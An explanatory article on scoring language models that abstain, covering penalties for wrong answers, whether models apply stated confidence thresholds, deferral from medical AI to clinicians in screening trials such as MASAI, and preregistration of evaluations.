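The two models tie when 22 − 26*L* = 24 − 75*L*, which gives *L* = 2/49, or about 0.04. Since OpenAI rounded the percentages, the true value could be from 0.02 to 0.06. A penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a threshold of 4%, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who wants an answer even when it is about 96% likely to be wrong.

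At penalties of 1 and 3, both models score worse than a model that declines every question. The newer model matches that score at a penalty of 22/26, or 0.85, and o4-mini matches it at 0.32.

But nobody told either model about a penalty. A model might have abstained more often if told that a wrong answer would lose it three points, and guessed more often if told there was no penalty.

### Open rubrics

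In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose telling the model how the test scores errors and abstentions. They call a question "open rubric" if it includes this information. For a threshold of 75%, for example, they instruct the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and tell it that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer.

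In a 2025 preprint from OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the penalty in advance because most tests reward guessing. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. If two models are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher accuracy. They reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, the grading instructions may place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains made-up facts.

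To see what the instruction changes, they ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with no stated rule and then with an instruction never to abstain:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

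With no rule stated, o4-mini had the higher accuracy. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was ahead, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions when told to guess, but its share of right answers rose by only about 6 percentage points. It was therefore right on roughly one in ten of the questions it had previously declined, which suggests that it had been declining questions it would probably have got wrong.

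Their main experiment asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues tested it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models from late 2025. Each cell gives the score without the check and then with it:

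| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their ordinary accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Under open rubrics, the check raised the score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

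The open rubric explains less of this result than it may seem to. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. At a penalty of 1, the check also raised scores when the models had not been told about the penalty, for example from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5, so the penalty was enough to make the check worthwhile without being stated. Stating the penalty improved the models' own decisions. Without any check, it raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

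The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still answered too often. When told to answer only if they were at least 75% or 90% likely to be right (penalties of 3 and 9), all four scored below zero without the check, meaning that the share of their answers that were right was below the stated threshold.

### Do models apply the stated threshold?

A model might abstain more under an open rubric because it compares its chance of being right with the threshold, or just because the prompt mentions abstaining. In November 2026, Moon tested these explanations on 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from four model families at three stages of training each. The questions were short factual ones from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets.

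Moon used the instruction from Kalai and colleagues, with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates:

| | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention (−0.8 percentage points). Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. A tester who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were obeying a strict threshold, even though they abstained about as often under a lenient one.

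Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to increase. But Moon also tested eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the line, some of them abstained on only 38–66% of the questions, and none of the eight changed its abstention rate by more than 5 points.

Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. For example, a model is inconsistent if it declines a question at a threshold of 50% but answers it at 90%, because declining implies a probability of being right of at most 50% and answering implies one above 90%. Without the extra line, the share of questions with such a contradiction ranged from 1% to 40% across the 12 versions and averaged 13.5%. Some contradictions could be noise, and the stated threshold might change the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

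With the line, contradictions were rare, and the models' behaviour was consistent with applying the threshold correctly to very low estimates of their own accuracy. Those estimates would have been far too low, because at the 50% threshold a calibrated score could have selected 46% of the questions to answer, with 71% of the answers right.

In another test, Moon told the model the probability that its answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate it. If the prompt gives that probability as 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. Moon's measure is 1 for a model that follows this rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold, and the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but changing the threshold still barely affected how often they answered real questions. A model can therefore appear to follow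 the rule when it is given the probability without applying the rule to its own answers.

The measured abstention rate also depends on the grader. Moon's main grader was a language model, which counted a reply as an abstention if it judged that the reply didn't attempt an answer. In the condition without the extra line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence, and the grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions even though they didn't. A simpler grader that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost no abstentions in three of the four families.

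Switching graders reversed one result. Under the main grader, models answered 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, but under the simpler grader they answered 3 points less often. Both results are poor, since a model that always acted on its stated confidence would show a difference of 100 points. The main grader is probably more trustworthy, because it agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample, compared with 84% for the simpler one. Under both graders, a higher threshold didn't increase abstention.

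### Thresholds and payoffs in larger models

Moon's models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the evidence from larger models is better, though still mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested four models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each, under stated thresholds from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence, measured earlier without an option to abstain, helped predict which questions they declined.

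But the models differed in how they applied the stated threshold. According to the fitted rule, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%. One extra point of confidence should offset one point of threshold, but it offset 1.8 points for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. Only DeepSeek's model came close to the correct value, at 1.05.

Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have declined none, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may have led GPT-4o to abstain more often than if the prompt had described it as giving no answer.

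Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced payoffs instead of a threshold. If a right answer earns *a*, a wrong one loses *b* and an abstention earns *g*, answering is better when the chance of being right exceeds (*b* + *g*) / (*a* + *b*). They tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini with questions from PopQA:

| Right / wrong / abstain | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Wrong among answers given |
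|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 28.5% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times larger had almost no effect, while making the reward for abstaining a hundred times larger had a clear one. Even with the larger reward, the rates that Zong and colleagues report imply that the model answered about 43% of the questions when it should have answered none. In theory, testers can replace a penalty for errors with a reward for abstaining, but this model responded to the two very differently, so a test result under one may not hold under the other.

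Zong and colleagues also measured whether the model abstained on the right questions. They made it guess after each abstention, then calculated the Youden index, which here is the abstention rate on questions it got wrong minus the rate on questions it got right. Their full prompt announced payoffs, asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's index was 0.44. Removing only the payoffs lowered it to 0.33, and removing only the request for a confidence score lowered it to 0.30, because the model then declined three quarters of the questions.

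With GPT-5 mini, a plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage, at 0.48. Across three models, the full prompt was better by 28.7% on average, but most of that gain came from one small Llama model. That model answered only 0.2% of the questions when simply prompted to say "I don't know" if uncertain, which resembles the effect of Moon's extra line.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

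If a model doesn't follow a stated threshold, the developer can make it answer every question and then withhold the answers that score below *t*. Moon tried this with P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, after recalibrating it on labelled questions. Raising the threshold then can't increase coverage. In the table, the gain over declining everything is coverage × (selective accuracy − *t*), averaged over the 12 versions:

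| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, outside threshold | Gain, "I abstain" line | Gain, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 50%. At 75%, the difference could be due to chance. At 90%, neither method gained much, because few of these models' answers are 90% likely to be right.

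The labels came from the same mix of questions as the test, which is the favourable case. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the recalibration to PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had declined them all. In the other direction, the recalibrated scores were too cautious, but the outside threshold still beat the "I abstain" line at 50%. The penalty determines how likely an answer must be to be correct before the system gives it, but a developer can still misestimate that likelihood on unfamiliar questions, just as a certified threshold can fail on them.

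*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of training, using Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 65% and 85%. In the first, they trained the model itself with rewards that penalized errors. They tried three changes to this training, and none gave a clear improvement.

One likely difficulty is the way this training compares replies. The algorithm samples several replies to a question and rewards each according to how much better it scored than the others. They scored a right answer 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. If all the sampled replies are answers, changing *t* moves every score by the same amount, so their differences stay the same. The model gets a direct signal about the threshold only when some of its replies are abstentions.

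In the second approach, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge whether its answers were right. Averaged over both thresholds, coverage on TriviaQA rose from 20.2% with the original model's calibrated P(True) to 30.9% with this selector, while the error rate among answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Almost all the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where only 2 of 2,000 answers had passed using P(True).

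The selector did not do well on a second dataset, NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, 46% of the answers it let through were wrong, and any error rate above 35% gives a score below zero. It still did better on average than the original score, but declining every question would have been better than using either. Part of the reason is that the grader required an exact match with a listed answer. A partial review found 19 correct NQ-Open answers that it had marked wrong, but correcting those still left the average slightly below zero.

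Moon's attempt at training shows another risk. A model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it had not seen. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. But with either set of training thresholds, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%, compared with 5% or fewer without that instruction.

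### Scoring over a range of penalties

A tester who doesn't know how costly errors will be can score the system at many penalties and average the results. On the scale that Terven and colleagues use, this average has a useful property. Suppose a system gives an answer a confidence of *q*, and shows the answer at every threshold below *q*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the answer earns

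*q* − *q*²/2 if it is right, and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong.

If the answer is right with probability *p* and the stated confidence is *q*, the expected score is *pq* − *q*²/2, which is highest when *q* = *p*. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% confidence gives an expected score of 0.320, while exaggerating to 99% lowers it to 0.302. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if accurate probabilities get the best expected score.

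This rule is closely related to the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If we subtract the Brier score from the outcome and halve the result, we get the two formulas above. Moon cites the general result that proper scoring rules are weighted averages of scores at single thresholds.

The choice of weights affects how much a confident wrong answer lowers the average. If a tester averages the original scores instead, in which a right answer always earns 1, a wrong answer earns *q* + ln(1 − *q*). At 99% confidence that is −3.6, compared with −0.49 on the other scale. Choosing the weights means deciding which users matter most, much as choosing an area under the risk-coverage curve does. But penalties are easier to connect to a real use than coverages are, and a tester can leave out penalties that no user would have. Unlike the risk-coverage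 curve, the average also depends on calibration.

An open-rubric test runs the model separately at each penalty, so the model's decisions don't have to come from a single confidence score. Moon's check for contradictions shows whether a single score could have produced those decisions.

Even without averaging, several penalties tell a reader more than one. These are approximate scores per 100 questions for two leading models from late 2026, worked out from Artificial Analysis' figures for AA-Omniscience:

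| Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −131 | 18 |

The lead changes at a penalty slightly above 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's score stays above zero even at a penalty of 9. None of the four models from 2025 scored above zero at that penalty without the consistency check, but they were tested on different questions.

High penalties also make scores noisier. Suppose a system gets 60% of 1,000 questions right and 5% wrong. Its score has a standard error of 1.9 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 1, and 6.8 points at a penalty of 9, because the result then depends mostly on about 50 errors. Grading mistakes also matter more. At a penalty of 9, the system loses 10 points if the grader marks one right answer as wrong. In Moon's experiment, changing the grades of two or three replies out of 500 for each model would have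 erased the outside threshold's advantage at 75% and 90%.

### Who sets the penalty, and when

Real users rarely say how bad a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An open-rubric score therefore doesn't measure how a model behaves when someone asks a question without stating a penalty. But a company that builds a product on a model can state the penalty in its instructions to the model, or apply the threshold outside the model. For a general chatbot, testers should also run the questions without a stated penalty and score the replies with one they chose beforehand. This measures whether the model's default caution suits that penalty.

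No single penalty is right for everyone. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any positive penalty fits that ranking. The people who will bear the consequences of errors are in the best position to choose the penalty, and they can start by asking how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. If a law firm would give up nine, the confidence threshold is 90%. If some kinds of error do much more harm than others, the firm needs a separate penalty for each kind.

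A developer can also pick the penalty after seeing the results. They could choose 0.5 to promote Claude Fable 5.1 or 1 to promote Gemini 4 Carbon, and call either choice reasonable. A larger test set would not prevent this, because changing the penalty changes what the test measures. A developer could also try several wordings of the prompt and report the best result. When Moon expressed the 75% threshold in three other ways, average abstention ranged from 10% to 35%. The tester therefore has to fix both the penalty and the exact prompt before the test.

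If the test did not state a penalty, publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers score the model with any penalty they choose. That doesn't work for an open-rubric test, because the model's replies may depend on the penalty in the prompt. A hospital can't use the counts from a run at a penalty of 1 to work out how the model would score if the prompt stated a penalty of 9, so the tester has to run the model again at 9.

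## Deferral to people

The penalty scores above give every abstention the same value. When a system defers to a person instead, the value of deferring depends on how well that person answers.

### Counting the person's errors

If an AI decides the cases it is confident about and doctors decide the rest, patients are exposed to the mistakes of both:

system error = coverage × AI error on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × human error on deferred cases

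Suppose the AI keeps 80% of cases and gets 4% of them wrong. Doctors working without it get 8% of all cases wrong, but 20% of the ones the AI defers. The system's error rate is 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 20%, or 7.2%. A developer who uses the doctors' overall 8% for the deferred cases gets 4.8%. The AI would then appear to reduce errors by 40%, when it would reduce them by only 10%.

The gain is small because the AI takes over only the cases it accepts. Doctors who get 8% wrong overall and 20% wrong on the deferred fifth must get 5% wrong on the other four fifths. The system therefore improves on doctors working alone by

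coverage × (human error on accepted cases − AI error on accepted cases)

which is 0.80 × (5% − 4%), or 0.8 percentage points. If the doctors got only 3% of the accepted cases wrong, the same AI would make care worse, and its selective accuracy would still be 96%. A certified threshold has the same gap, since the certificate covers only the AI's own errors.

### Why deferred cases tend to be harder

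Blurred or ambiguous images are hard for people as well as for AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the task is to say whether an animal is present. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

They then showed 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online. Without seeing the AI's answer, these people were right on 66% of the images the AI had got right, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, about the same as guessing. Weighting the two figures by the AI's accuracy on deferred images gives about 60%, barely better than the AI. A different group, the volunteers who originally labelled the photographs, were right about 96% of the time. Using that figure in the formula would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of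 the people in the experiment.

People and AI don't always struggle with the same cases. An image from an unfamiliar scanner may leave the AI unsure but give a radiologist no trouble. Testers therefore have to measure human error specifically on the deferred cases.

### Confidence thresholds and learned deferral

A threshold on the AI's confidence ignores whether the person would do any better. Learned deferral also predicts the person's chance of being right, and sends a case to the person when that chance is higher than the AI's. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

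| Kind of case | Share of cases | AI error | Doctors' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Faint | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Unusual | 15% | 15% | 2% |

Suppose the doctors have time for 15% of the cases and the AI's confidence is well calibrated. A confidence threshold defers the faint cases, and the system error is 7.4%. This is higher than the AI's error of 6.65% when working alone, because the doctors are even worse than the AI at faint cases. Learned deferral sends the doctors the unusual cases instead, and the system error falls to 4.7%.

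However, learned deferral needs more data, because the developer must have both the person's answer and the correct one for every case used to fit the rule. Some methods also train the AI and the deferral rule together, which a hospital can't do with a finished commercial product.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system designed for such products. CoDoC estimates from past cases how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each AI confidence score, and it defers to the clinicians in the score ranges where they did better. It uses only this score, so it can't distinguish two cases with the same score, even if a doctor would find one of them easy.

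CoDoC also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. When the data include few ill patients, many thresholds fit equally well, and a developer who searches for the best one may pick one that does poorly on new patients. Smoothing and searching gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but smoothing did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers available for fitting.

### Limited staff time

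Bondi and colleagues account for staff time when choosing thresholds. Their AI defers images whose scores fall between two thresholds. They try every pair on a grid, discard the pairs that lead the AI to defer more than a set share of images, and keep the remaining pair with the highest system accuracy.

Bondi and colleagues settled on deferring 1% of images, which would leave about 1,000 of 109,000 a month for people to check. They estimate that this would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for checking everything. But the 302-hour estimate is based on ten seconds per image, and they also say easy images take about one second. At that speed, checking everything would take a little over 30 hours.

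Deferred cases usually take longer to review than the ones the AI handles itself. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, timed radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The AI tagged 59% as normal, so removing those would cut reading time by only about 46%.

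The daily number of deferrals also varies. A clinic that sees 200 patients a day and defers 20% of them will defer 40 on average, but by chance the number will exceed 45 on about one day in six. If the clinic lets the AI decide the deferred cases that staff don't have time to review, it has in effect lowered the threshold for the day, and the error rate measured at the original threshold no longer applies.

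### Two retrospective studies of screening

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a conference discusses any case that either finds suspicious. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated an AI that takes over some of one radiologist's decisions. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study.

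The AI gives each examination a score and has two thresholds. It classifies examinations below the lower one as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, and leaves the rest to the radiologist. Leibig and colleagues chose both thresholds on validation data from six screening sites. They then applied them unchanged to other women from those sites and to 82,851 examinations from two new sites. These are the results at the new sites, with sensitivity again the share of cancers caught and specificity the share of healthy women cleared:

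| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist over all examinations, but better on the ones where it was confident, so the combination beat both. It correctly classified 63% of examinations as normal without a radiologist.

Leibig and colleagues also published the results for 15 other pairs of thresholds. At the new sites, sensitivity ranged from 86.8% to 93.3% across the 16 pairs, and half of them outperformed the radiologist on both measures. The pair they had chosen in advance did not score highest on either measure, and readers who value sensitivity more can pick another.

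However, the data include only cancers that the screening programme found. Cancers that both radiologists missed were not in the test, so the true sensitivity of the radiologists and of the AI is probably lower.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past breast screening cases from Britain. They fitted the deferral rule on 12,169 cases, used about 48,600 more to choose among versions of it, and then used the test set only once. It contained 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a breast cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In one version, CoDoC deferred to the usual British process of two readers, with a third opinion where needed:

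| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual process without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting that favours specificity reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It lowered the false-positive rate from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, although the abstract gives 25%.

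In the setting that favours sensitivity, specificity fell by one percentage point. Dvijotham and colleagues call this "non-inferior" because they could rule out a fall of more than five points. That margin is very generous for screening, because a fall of five points would mean 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women, more than doubling the usual number.

Some of the other test sets were small. One American set had about 30 cancers, and both CoDoC and the radiologists caught 96.7% of them, or 29 out of 30. One more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

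They also applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using data on 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Deferring some X-rays to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the AI alone with three of the systems, but brought no gain with the other two.

To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues deliberately chose the thresholds on the test data, with up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral. This should make the results look too good, so it gives an upper limit on what any deferral rule based on those scores could achieve. For the two best AI systems, even that limit was barely better than the AI alone. Choosing thresholds after the fact is useful here because it can show that deferral isn't worth trying.

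### A referral study without a human reader

Albzour and Lam's September 2026 study of cervical cell images is about referral to a specialist, but no specialist took part. They report that their two-model ensemble could keep 72.8% (the post-hoc figure mentioned earlier) of the images before its first error, and that the single model could keep only 18.3%.

The ensemble made 25 errors on 917 images, all of them among the roughly 249 images it would refer to a specialist. It was therefore right on about 90% of those 249, so referral would lower the total number of errors only if the specialist got fewer than about 10% of them wrong. The specialist may well be that accurate, but the study can't show it.

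The dataset also has almost three abnormal cells for every normal one, while most samples in real screening are normal. The ensemble made fewer errors overall than the single model, but it missed 14 abnormal cells while the single model missed 10. The study can show that the ensemble's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones on these images, but not how accurate a clinic using the ensemble would be.

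### How people respond to a deferral

Leibig et al. and Dvijotham et al. used decisions that radiologists had made without AI. Their simulations assume that the radiologists would decide the deferred cases the same way if they knew that an AI had deferred them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The rest saw only some of them, with a message in place of the others that the model was deferring to them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along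 with a few right ones. These are the results for the predictions they marked for withholding:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped the clinicians from overtreating, but they still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction about a disease to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed that it didn't mean that. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

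Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the increase in missed treatments, which was about the same in both AI groups. The comparison between those two groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but the paper's main text reports treatment decisions. The diagnosis results, in an appendix, were similar.

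In the Serengeti experiment, telling participants that the AI had deferred, without showing them its answer, raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Seeing the AI's answer lowered accuracy across all conditions. The effect of a deferral message therefore seems to depend on the task and on what else the person sees.

Even a modest effect can cancel the benefit of deferral. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the doctors' error rate on deferred cases rises from 20% to 25% because they know the AI deferred. The system's error rate then becomes 8.2%, which is higher than the 8% for doctors working without AI.

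People can also overrule the AI on cases where it is confident. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept all of its confident classifications, so their simulation could not represent this choice. Eisemann and colleagues observed what radiologists did with a later version of the same product in ordinary German screening. When a radiologist judged an examination normal and the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the rejected alerts were surely false alarms.

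Eisemann and colleagues found that, after statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and they used it more often on examinations it had tagged as normal. The adjustment was meant to correct for this, but it is less reliable than assigning women at random.

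### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to standard screening and half to AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. Because the cutoff determined how many radiologists read each examination, the investigators had to set it before they could know the outcome.

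The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's final screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's stated aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

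Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, adds that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. These results include any changes in the radiologists' behavior caused by the AI, but they can't show how much of the benefit came from the cutoff and how much from the marks on the images.

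MASAI also doesn't show what would happen if the AI decided any cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues estimated this for the German programme by assuming that nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. That count excludes any cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

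### Using a fixed threshold at a new site

The MASAI investigators could not have inflated their results by choosing a favorable cutoff afterwards. But they tested only one cutoff, so the trial can't show whether also sending scores of 9 to two radiologists would have been better. Other hospitals will have different patients, scanners and radiologists, any of which can change the share of cases deferred or either error rate in the formula.

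Leibig and colleagues' fixed thresholds worked fairly well at the two new sites. The AI correctly classified 63.0% of examinations as normal, compared with 60.7% at the original sites, and sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.0. But all eight sites belonged to the same national programme.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested a bigger change by taking the AI they had used in Britain to an American screening centre, where it did noticeably worse. After they refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer, CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the radiologists. This is good evidence for refitting the rule locally, but it doesn't show whether the British thresholds would have worked unchanged.

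A software update can change what a cutoff means even at the same hospital. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The old version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the new version to 93.5%. A hospital that installs the new version and keeps the cutoff at 10 is no longer using the system that the trial tested, even though the change looks like an improvement.

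A new site can run the AI in the background for a few weeks, without showing anyone the results, to see how many cases it would defer and whether the staff could handle them. Measuring errors takes much longer. Radiologists in the German study found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so a site that screens 10,000 women a year would find about 60. At the rate in that study, fewer than one of those 60 would be in an examination that the AI had tagged as normal. Sites that use the same software version and cutoff would therefore have to pool their results to learn how often the AI misses a cancer.

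## Preregistration

The MASAI investigators had to choose their cutoff before they could know the outcome, but a developer testing a language model can look at the results first and then choose the threshold, the measure and the questions to report. The developer can give up that freedom by preregistering, which means publishing, before seeing any results, a dated record of what they will measure and how.

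Some journals go further and offer registered reports. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) explain in *Comparing dream to reality* that the journal reviews the plan before the study begins and guarantees to publish an accepted study once the data are in. Preregistration makes it harder to change the target after a disappointing result, and a registered report also keeps that result from going unpublished.

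### What a held-out set leaves open

A held-out test set protects the estimate, but the developer can still decide afterwards which estimate to publish.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about predicting how often people will repost a message on social media. If the task is to predict whether a message gets at least 10 reposts, accuracy can be close to 100%, largely because few messages get that many. If it is to predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. Both results could replicate on new data, and a researcher who had tried both tasks could choose to report only the first.

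Their remedy is a two-stage form. Before training a model, the researcher writes down the outcome, the data split, the measure of success and any threshold it needs. After training but before the test, the researcher describes the finished model, lists any changes to the plan, and states whether they have already seen the test data. This suits a system that abstains, because the developer can fix the measure and the minimum coverage in the first stage and the confidence threshold in the second.

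Hofman and colleagues had six PhD students use the preregistration form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. They asked the students what they would do if test accuracy was lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, and two of those three thought they could keep revising the registration. Six students are too few to estimate how common such misunderstandings are, but some clearly still didn't understand the form's purpose after filling it in.

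### Heart trials and psychology papers

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. All had money from the same American government institute, which began registering its trials around 2000:

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
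| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

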